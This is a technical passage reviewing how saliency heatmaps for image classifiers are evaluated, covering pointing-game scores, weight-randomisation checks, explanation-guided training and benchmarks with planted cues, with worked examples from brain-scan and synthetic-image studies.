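Experimenters planted the dots, so they knew what a faithful heatmap should show, but in most real cases nobody knows this. For example, in the brain scan study that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues published in November 2026, scores differ sharply between two kinds of tumour, and the reasons are still uncertain.

The team fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". It classified 97.90% of 1,000 test scans correctly. They then applied the same ten explanation methods as on PASCAL VOC to 859 scans with tumours and compared the heatmaps with outlines of the tumours. They had chosen their own method's settings using separate scans.

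Gliomas and meningiomas can be compared because the network recognised them equally well, with an F1 score of 0.97 for each, and they are similar in size. The lift also adjusts for the remaining size difference.

| | Gliomas | Meningiomas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 254 | 305 |
| Average share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% |
| Median lift, SVD-Fusion CAM (two layers) | 1.73 | 4.20 |
| Median lift, HiResCAM | 1.35 | 3.74 |
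| Median lift, Grad-CAM | 1.30 | 3.01 |
| Median lift, LayerCAM | 1.50 | 2.21 |
| Pointing game, SVD-Fusion CAM (two layers) | 23.6% | 75.1% |
| Pointing game, HiResCAM | 12.2% | 55.7% |
| Pointing game, LayerCAM | 20.1% | 57.7% |

All ten methods had a higher lift and a higher pointing game score on meningiomas. This agreement suggests that the cause lies in the network or the scans rather than in a quirk of one method. But all ten build their heatmaps from the same kind of feature maps, so they could share a weakness.

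Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect, from how gliomas grow, that the network uses the tissue around them. Meningiomas have sharp edges and look fairly uniform on these scans, so the features that identify them lie mostly inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, have unclear edges and cause swelling around them. The network may have recognised gliomas partly by this swelling, or by the way the tumour displaces the rest of the brain. Both signs lie outside the outline, so a faithful heatmap would get a low score.

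This is medically reasonable, and using such signs might not be a fault, since the tumour causes them. But the team did not test the explanation. They measured how predictions changed as they removed or restored pixels, but reported the results for all the tumours together. At one point they write that the remaining difference must come from the evidence the network uses, which is more than their results can establish. Elsewhere they more cautiously call it a possible instance of reliance on context.

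Other explanations remain possible. Gliomas have unclear edges, so some of the heatmap's errors could be errors in the annotation. The methods may also be worse at showing evidence spread over a large, diffuse area. Or the network might have used something unrelated to the tumour. Its scans come from the BRISC collection, and *BRISC* (2025) lists among its sources the brain scans in which the choice of slice gives away the tumour type. The cue may therefore have been available, but this doesn't show that the network used it.

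If errors are scattered evenly over the image, b in the formula is about 0.04 for both kinds of tumour. Two cases then fit the pointing game scores of SVD-Fusion CAM equally well. In the first, the method found the evidence 80% of the time for both kinds, but the network used the tumour itself in about 93% of the meningiomas and only 29% of the gliomas. In the second, the network used the tumour in 93% of both, but the method found the evidence in 80% of the meningiomas and only 22% of the gliomas. Covering the tissue around the tumours and running the network again would help to distinguish the two, because the prediction "glioma" should weaken much more in the first case.

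## How a wrong heatmap can score well

A wrong heatmap can also score well on a localisation test. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright line but the heatmap highlights the horse's head, the heatmap is scored as a hit. This kind of heatmap is harder to notice than a faithful one that misses the object, because it looks right and so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Some explanation methods produce wrong heatmaps that score well because the methods barely use the model. Training can also move heatmaps onto the object without changing the classifier's evidence as much, and people can manipulate heatmaps on purpose.

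### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no classifier and no training, yet it will outline a bird photographed against a plain sky. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular explanation methods produce heatmaps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output.

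One check replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The experimenter computes a heatmap with the trained network, randomises the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computes the heatmap again. The experimenter then repeats this one layer at a time, working down until every layer is random. If the heatmap stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on what the network learned, so it cannot reveal that the network relies on a source tag or any other cue from the training data.

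Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps by two measures of visual similarity and by rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way, which makes its heatmaps clean and attractive.

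The second check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. For handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Randomising several blocks of a classifier's layers left the outline of a bird visible in heatmaps made by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. However, the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero when signs were taken into account. The outline remains because the image is part of the product. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 3, where the zeros are black background and the other two belong to a digit. Multiplying them by the random weights 2, −1, −3 and 1 gives 0, 0, −15 and 3. Whatever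 the weights are, all the non-zero scores lie on the digit, so a localisation test that ignores signs would give this heatmap a perfect score.

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) traced a large part of the problem to removing negative values. In a picture of a dog on a sofa, some features count for "dog" and against "sofa". If a method keeps the signs, these features cancel out or drop out of the sofa's heatmap. If it makes every contribution positive, all conspicuous features add up, whichever class the heatmap is meant to explain.

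They tested this by changing one step of Grad-CAM so that it ignored signs when adding up the feature maps. They then compared the heatmaps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores, a measure that *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The similarity rose from 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM to 0.69 for the altered version. It was 0.99 for Guided Backpropagation and for a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. These results do not undermine the source-tag finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the photographs.

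Using photographs with several classes makes it somewhat harder for such methods to score well in the pointing game. On these photographs, ordinary Grad-CAM scored 74.1% and the altered version 60.4%. Khakzar and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which they used the heatmap for the network's top class to look for every object in the picture. Grad-CAM fell to 48.9%, but the altered version still scored 58.1%, so the choice of class hardly affected its score. The ordinary game would not expose this fault in photographs with only one conspicuous object.

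Using earlier layers to get finer heatmaps can make the problem worse. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a network's features distinguish less between classes the closer they are to the input. A heatmap from an early layer can therefore be sharp enough to hit a small object but contain little information about why the network produced its answer.

### Limits of the weight-randomisation check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the check because of the images. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, just as a trained one does. Faithful heatmaps for the two networks would then look alike.

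Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different evidence from an untrained one. For one task, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A network trained on these pairs classified about 77% of the test images correctly. Its Guided Backpropagation heatmap highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's heatmap highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld still thought that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they concluded that comparing heatmaps from trained and untrained networks might be too weak a check to separate the available methods.

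Passing the check is also weak evidence, because random noise passes it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a similarity measure that researchers often use in the check. One of its two factors is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that returned new random noise every time would therefore do very well. This gives noisy gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

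Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful heatmap should often stay partly the same after randomisation. When experimenters randomise only the upper layers, the lower ones still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake blank before and after. In some networks, connections that bypass the randomised layer also preserve much of the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients in the randomisation check, but clearly outperformed them in tests that covered parts of the image.

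The check is therefore better for identifying suspect methods than for ranking methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic while acknowledging the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

### LayerCAM on brain scans

In their November 2026 study of brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the pointing game and the weight-randomisation check. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map separately, had the highest pointing game score of the eight existing methods. The table compares the pointing game scores with the rank correlation between heatmaps made before and after the team randomised only the classifier head, the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores.

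| Method | Pointing game | Correlation after randomising the head |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM (two layers) | 43.31% | 0.280 |
| LayerCAM | 30.73% | 0.920 |
| HiResCAM | 25.38% | 0.265 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.63% | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.91% | 0.330 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12.22% | 1.000 |

LayerCAM's heatmaps hardly changed even though the network could no longer classify anything. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore regard LayerCAM's pointing game score as weak evidence that it explains the network well. LayerCAM also did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in two tests that remove or restore pixels and record the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues' finding may explain why the heatmaps changed so little, since LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both discard negative gradients.

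The team also concludes that LayerCAM's heatmaps depend largely on image structure and not on what the network learned, which goes somewhat further than the results support. Randomising the head leaves the trained features below it in place, and LayerCAM's correlation fell to between 0.55 and 0.58 when the team randomised deeper layers as well. The heatmaps seem to depend partly on the learned features but very little on how the head uses them to classify the image. This is still a serious weakness for detecting reliance on context, because if the features respond to both the tumour and the swelling around it, the head determines which of the two the classification depends on.

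The correlations come from 60 scans and five random draws, and they varied little between draws at this stage. However, the team applied every existing method only to the last convolutional layer. LayerCAM is designed to use earlier layers as well, so the result may not hold for LayerCAM as people normally use it.

Eigen-CAM, by contrast, had one of the lowest pointing game scores. It uses only the feature maps and ignores the class scores, so randomising the head cannot change its heatmaps. Such a method scores well only if the features it highlights happen to lie on the annotated object.

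### Training a model to have better heatmaps

Explanation-guided training tries to correct a context-reliant classifier by adding a second term to its loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when the heatmap disagrees with the annotation, for example when it has high scores outside the object. The number λ sets how much this loss counts in training. The loss is meant to stop the classifier from using the context, but training can also reduce it by changing only the heatmap.

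Suppose a classifier's score for "horse" is min(1, 5t), where t is the strength of the source tag, from 0 to 1. At full strength, slightly changing the tag has no effect on the score, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient heatmap leaves the tag blank. The explanation loss would therefore be zero, even though the classifier relies entirely on the tag and removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0.

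*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks with corrected heatmaps also do better on new data. The first experiment used artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two. During training, a small box in one of the lower corners indicated the answer, but in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0 on the test images. Across training methods, networks with better heatmaps also did better on them.

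This relationship disappeared on X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital archive in training but from another in the test. The mask, which marks the region the network should use, excluded the edges of the X-ray. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam had entered the patient's chest from the front or the back. The mask for this task was a set of boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table gives averages over ten training runs. IoU measures how well gradient heatmaps matched the mask.

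| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar internal features with and without shuffling (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the mask (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, and its heatmaps matched the boxes slightly less well than the ordinary network's. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether heatmaps could reveal why a network fails on new data.

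That conclusion may be too broad, since the experiments used small training sets and large, artificial shifts between training and test. The cue was also present inside the mask. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could keep using the hospital as a cue while its heatmap moved to the lungs. The results are stronger evidence against the narrower assumption that a heatmap inside the mask means the cue is gone.

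Akter and colleagues found a similar gap in their October 2026 brain scan study. The table compares their ordinary network with one they trained to give consistent heatmaps for flipped or cropped scans.

| Test | Ordinary network | Network trained for consistent heatmaps | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
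| IROF, which removes whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Akter and colleagues split the data five ways by patient. The changes in deletion and insertion were no larger than the typical variation between splits, while the gain in the pointing game was about twice that variation. Results were also inconsistent across tumour types, with insertion falling from 0.96 to 0.90 for meningiomas but rising from 0.81 to 0.92 for gliomas. Because they used one dataset and one random seed, they cannot rule out a real gain in faithfulness. Still, their results show that the pointing game can improve clearly while the evidence for a gain in faithfulness is mixed.

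### Three kinds of cue in one benchmark

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a benchmark that measures changes in the heatmaps and in the classifier's behaviour separately. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to classify the garment. Three versions of the dataset each added a different cue: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background associated with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

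The team compared training methods that constrain the heatmap with methods that change the training images. One method penalised heatmap scores outside the garment, and another pushed the heatmap to match the garment's outline. A third also trained the network on foreground-only images, which show the garment without its background. The team then tested the networks on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

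Constraining the heatmap raised the share of its total score that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on foreground-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. Anyone who judged the methods by their heatmaps would have preferred the ones that did less to correct the classifier.

To see what evidence the networks used, the team also tested them on foreground-only and cue-only images and calculated

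foreground preference = accuracy on foreground-only images − accuracy on cue-only images

A network that correctly classifies 70% of the foreground-only images and 40% of the cue-only images has a preference of 30 points. Ordinary networks trained with the coloured square had a negative preference at every strength of the cue. Foreground-only training shifted the preference towards the garment most reliably, especially with the square and strongly correlated backgrounds. It had less effect with the colour cast, which also covers the garment and so remains when the background is removed.

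The team used gradients to guide training, and gradient-based heatmaps improved most. Heatmaps from occlusion and LIME, which do not use gradients, improved less and not as consistently. If the networks had switched fully to using the garment, these heatmaps would probably have moved there too. The uneven improvement suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the evidence the networks used.

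Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it directly. Their benchmark uses small, artificial images, so the effects may be larger or smaller in real applications. But because they controlled the cues, they could show that better heatmaps did not consistently mean that the classifier relied less on the cue.

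### Manipulated heatmaps

People can also deliberately change a heatmap a great deal while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers that demonstrated attacks on explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues cite later work on altered images and on models trained to give misleading explanations.

A prediction contains only a few numbers, one for each class, whereas a heatmap contains thousands, so many different heatmaps are compatible with almost the same predictions. An accuracy test would therefore not detect that a heatmap had been manipulated, and a localisation test would give it a high score if it lay on the object. This matters most when someone uses heatmaps to inspect a classifier from a supplier who wants it to pass.

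### What happens when people choose by localisation score

Researchers are more likely to misjudge heatmaps when they compare many methods or models and keep the one with the best localisation score. The score rises when more of the heatmap falls on the object, whether or not the classifier used the object. Heatmaps that always highlight the object therefore have an advantage over heatmaps that highlight the context when the classifier relied on it.

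The formula from the previous section gives an idea of how large this advantage can be. Suppose a method ignores the classifier and always points at the most conspicuous thing in the picture, which is the annotated object in 80% of the images. It scores 80% for every classifier. An accurate method with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 scores

0.9r + 0.03

where r is again the share of images in which the decisive evidence lies on the object. The accurate method beats the one that ignores the classifier only if r is above about 0.86. The worse the classifier's reliance on context, the more clearly the test favours the method that cannot reveal it.

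Choosing between models by IoU has the same problem. In the pneumonia task of Viviano and colleagues, it would select the network with an AUC of 0.49 over the one with 0.68.

The same issue arises when choosing settings within one method. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the layers for SVD-Fusion CAM by averaging three localisation scores. On the brain scans, adding a finer layer raised the pointing game score from 25.84% to 43.31%, but the deletion score worsened from 0.45 to 0.51. The team attributes this to the deletion test being less reliable on scans, because removing tissue creates images unlike any the network has seen. That may be right, and the method did pass the weight-randomisation check. But someone who looked only at localisation would have missed the disagreement. Sagemüller and Verdier advise against making the pointing game the main criterion for a good method.

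### Where explanation-guided training helps

Annotations can still be useful in training. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 on test images in which the cue had reversed. In the heart task, GradMask improved the heatmaps and slightly raised the AUC. On the artificial crosses, penalising gradients outside the mask kept networks from relying on the box, though training was unstable.

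The benefit seems largest when the classifier relies heavily on a cue that people can separate from the object. Dembinsky and colleagues found the clearest gains for strongly correlated squares and backgrounds, and no noteworthy gain on images without a cue. For the colour cast, constraining the heatmap was more competitive with foreground-only training, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

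A box around an object records where the object is, which may differ from the evidence a good classifier should use. Dembinsky and colleagues contrast such boxes with the target heatmaps in a study on detecting cracks in materials, which were based on the physical stress around the crack tip. They accept that constraining heatmaps can be useful when the target has such a causal basis.

Removing the context can also reduce performance if it contains useful evidence. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between pneumonia and the direction of the X-ray, the ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with only 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for the network trained with shuffled surroundings. Developers therefore need test images in which the suspected cue no longer goes with the label. Dembinsky and colleagues used such images to choose λ, so they selected each network by its accuracy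 without the cue rather than by how its heatmaps looked.

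## Tests in which the evidence the model uses is known

Localisation tests misjudge heatmaps because nobody knows in advance whether the classifier used the annotated object. Experimenters can avoid this problem by constructing the images or the classifier so that they know which part of each image the classifier uses. They then score the heatmap against that region instead of the object. For example, if a classifier relies on a copyright line planted in horse images, a heatmap scores well for highlighting the line rather than the horse.

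In these tests, all the evidence lies in the region that counts as right, so r is 1 in the earlier formula for the expected score. The formula becomes a + (1 − a)b, where a is the method's accuracy. Of two methods with the same b, the more accurate one always scores higher. The hard part is making sure that the classifier uses the evidence the experimenters intended.

### Objects pasted on scenes

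Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object in each image and the other to name the scene. They made the images by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of COCO photographs and pasting each one at a random place on a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. The dataset, called BAM, has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene.

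Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither helps to predict the other. To check what the networks used, Yang and Kim removed the object or replaced the scene with plain grey. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
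| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network did well with its intended evidence alone and could only guess without it. Yang and Kim still did not claim to know how high a heatmap's values on a dog should be. They claimed only that the values should be higher for the network that names objects, and measured the difference:

contrast = average score on the object for the object network − average score on the object for the scene network

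If a method's heatmaps average 0.6 on the dog for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the contrast is 0.4. A method that highlights the dog equally for both networks has a contrast of zero, although it could do very well in the pointing game.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods. Only TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" without drawing a heatmap, did better.

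Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks for which a pasted dog mattered to different degrees. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered it only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed these drops in accuracy. Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed and always showed the dog's edges, much as they had when experimenters randomised a network's weights.

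In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most methods still scored the dog much higher than the piece of scene it covered, in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions, but plain gradients had a low contrast between the two original networks, so the ranking of methods depended on the test even within this benchmark.

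### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky and every dog on a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and forests with no animals, it gave the label paired with the background for 97% of the images, so it had learned to use the background.

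They compared the heatmaps with two reference masks. One gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. The other multiplies this mask by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background without an animal. They scored each comparison with SSIM, the visual similarity score from the weight-randomisation checks, and averaged the scores over 190 images. The table shows six of the 15 methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. The last two methods in the table combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image.

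| Method | Similarity to the plain background mask | Similarity to the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Changing the mask moves VarGrad from nearly last to first. The plain mask is appropriate only if the network uses the whole background evenly, but the network might rely on a few bamboo stems. The weighted mask doesn't require even use, but it includes the method's own output, so a method scores higher if its heatmaps with and without the animal are similar, even if they highlight the wrong part of the background.

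Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal a background cue, though people who saw the heatmaps were still unsure whether to reject the model. The high scores support the conclusion that most of the methods can reveal the cue, but the scores are too close to show which method is best.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. The earlier test on empty backgrounds had shown that the background was sufficient for classification, but not that the network ignored the animal. A heatmap that partly highlighted the bird could therefore have been faithful, even though scoring it against the plain mask would have counted it as partly wrong.

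They also pointed out that a background with a dog cut out of it still contains the dog's outline. A heatmap that highlights everything except the dog could mean that the network uses the bamboo background, or that it recognises the dog's outline.

Yang and Kim had tested their networks with each kind of evidence missing, which answers part of this criticism. Zhou and colleagues replied that images with a grey background are unlike anything in the training set, so a network might fail on them for that reason alone. This objection seems weaker for the object network, which did slightly better on grey backgrounds than on real scenes.

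### Why planting a cue is not enough

An experiment in *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trained a network on only two images, shows how far a trained network can depart from its designers' intentions. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Both objects in each image indicated the class, and the network classified both images correctly.

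The team then split each image into two images, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network correctly classified 100% of the images with only the edge object, but 50% of those with only the central object, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to use the edge objects and ignore the central ones.

A test that used both objects as its reference would have given a faithful heatmap a lower score for leaving the centre blank. Training on two images is an extreme case, but the experiment proves that perfect accuracy on data with known cues does not show which cues a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues relate this to the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information.

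### Making the planted cue necessary

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this problem by making all the other evidence useless. They collected photographs of similar bird species from Flickr and trained networks to tell two species apart. Before training, they kept each photograph's label with probability r and otherwise swapped it for the other species' label. They then added a cue that depended on the resulting label, such as a watermark on every photograph now labelled "common tern".

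A network that ignores the cue can only predict the original species, so its expected accuracy is limited:

highest expected accuracy without the cue = the larger of r and 1 − r

At r = 0.7, for example, any network that is reliably right more than 70% of the time must be using the cue. At r = 0.5 the labels are random and only the cue predicts them, so a network that doesn't use the cue has less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test photographs. Unlike the test on empty skies and forests, this check needs no unusual images, because the accuracy alone shows that the network uses the cue.

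The region used to score a heatmap must include every place where a cue could have appeared. Suppose one species has a watermark at the top of the photograph and the other has one at the bottom. A network could use only the top of the photograph and predict the second species when there is no watermark there. A heatmap that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including BAM, often failed to account for this possibility.

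They trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, using five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of noise and a stripe of altered colour. They kept the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy and measured the share of each heatmap's total score that fell in the cue's region. This share, which is the energy score with the cue in place of the object, should have been close to 100%.

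None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this level consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes on average when combined with different sets of other parts. It put 69% of its score in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, a lift of only about 1.7. Heatmaps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a network had rejected a class.

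Other results are also discouraging for anyone looking for unknown cues. A network must rely more on the cue as it trains and becomes more accurate, but only SHAP's heatmaps for watermarks consistently showed this increase. SHAP also revealed large watermarks better than small ones, although people need the most help with cues they can hardly see.

At values of r above 0.5, the bird carries some information too, so a faithful heatmap may divide its score between the bird and the cue. Zhou and colleagues worked out a reasonable division with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages how much a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. For a network with perfect accuracy at r = 0.8, the cue raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it comes first, and from at most 80% to 100% if it comes after the bird, an average of at least 35 points. The bird adds at most 30 points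 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of at most 15. The cue should therefore get at least 35/50, or 70%, of the score. SHAP approximates Shapley values, yet it clearly followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

A watermark may also get a high score just because it is conspicuous. A comparison with networks that gain nothing from the watermark can rule this out. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this comparison with photographs of cats and dogs. In one dataset the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another it is on half of each, and in a third the training images have no watermark. The paper concludes that heatmaps depend on how conspicuous a feature is and not on how much it helps with the task. If that holds more widely, a highlighted watermark would be a reason to test whether the classifier uses it, but weak evidence that it does.

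### Synthetic scenes

Researchers can also remove alternative evidence by generating the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that generates the question also identifies the object in question, which becomes the reference mask. A question about a different object in the same picture has a different mask, so a method that highlights every object cannot score well.

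The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the table gives average scores for these, with a separate column for objects of at least 1,000 pixels. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Excitation Backprop method together with the pointing game.

| Method | Energy score | Rank accuracy | Energy score, large objects |
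|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Some of these differences depend on the settings and the objects. The team chose the best version of each method using the same benchmark, which people cannot do when they don't know where the evidence lies. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the pictures as the baseline image, but only 0.27 with a black one. On large objects, plain gradients overtook both integrated gradients and Guided Backprop. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to develop LRP, although others can use the data and code to repeat the comparison.

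The paper uses questions about colour to check that the network uses the right object, since only the object itself shows its colour. LRP scored 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all the simple ones, and the scores of most other methods also changed little. The team infers that the network focuses on the target object whatever the question. This check is partly circular, because it uses heatmaps to justify the masks against which heatmaps are then scored. The network may also need information from other objects to tell which one is the tiny sphere, and shadows, which the masks leave out, could help it recognise a shape.

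Even so, these uncertainties could hardly explain Grad-CAM's score. Only 32% of its energy fell on any object, compared with 96% for LRP. Most of Grad-CAM's energy fell on the grey surface, which is the same in every picture and contains no information about the answer.

The results seem to conflict with the weight-randomisation check, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. The CLEVR-XAI team suspects that randomising a network's weights is too different from explaining a real prediction. But the two results are compatible, because a heatmap can depend strongly on what the network has learned and still be too coarse to locate a small sphere.

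Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, created a synthetic dataset with much busier backgrounds. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some in outline, on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They randomly varied each shape's colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so the background cannot indicate the class, and the test images use backgrounds that did not appear in training.

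Four networks, including a vision transformer, reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have found the evidence in the shapes. But a network could recognise a square by one corner, just as the *AttributionLab* network used only the edge objects. A heatmap that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but match the mask poorly. The dataset is therefore better for detecting heatmaps that wrongly highlight the background than for judging how much of the shape a heatmap should cover.

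Domeniconi and colleagues mainly used the dataset to compare heatmap scores designed for cases where the location of the evidence is unknown. They measured how closely each score followed the heatmaps' agreement with the shapes. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept, did worst. ARCC, a combined score of their own, did best.

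When ARCC was applied to ImageNet photographs, the ranking of explanation methods depended heavily on the network. DeepLift, a relative of LRP, had the highest score on one network (0.54) and tied for last on another (0.07). A ranking from one benchmark and one network may therefore be a poor guide to how the same methods will do on a different network.

### Grids of photographs

Grid tests use real photographs and ordinary trained networks. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) introduced the grid pointing game. The experimenter chooses photographs of different classes that the network recognises with high confidence, arranges them in a grid, for example two by two, and computes the heatmap for one class. The test measures the share of the heatmap's positive score that falls in that class's cell. A uniform heatmap scores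 25% on a two-by-two grid.

The test counts the whole photograph as the correct region, including its context. If a network recognises a boat by the water, the water is in the same cell as the boat, so a faithful heatmap scores highly. This removes the main fault of the ordinary pointing game and requires no hand-drawn boxes.

However, another cell may contain evidence for the same class. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, the network may use the ears of one dog as evidence for the other breed, and a faithful heatmap would highlight both dogs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore introduced a version called DiFull, in which one cell cannot influence the score for another cell's class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended it to more networks and methods in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

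DiFull passes each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification head. The score for the top left photograph then depends only on that photograph. The bottom right corner also contains a photograph of the same class. A method that highlights it is certainly wrong, because changing it could not affect that score.

Grad-CAM made this error because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. If a feature map responds to dogs' ears and the top left dog gives it a positive weight, Grad-CAM applies that weight to the ears of both dogs. Grad-CAM therefore did worse on DiFull than in the ordinary grid game. LayerCAM, which uses separate weights for each cell, did not have this problem.

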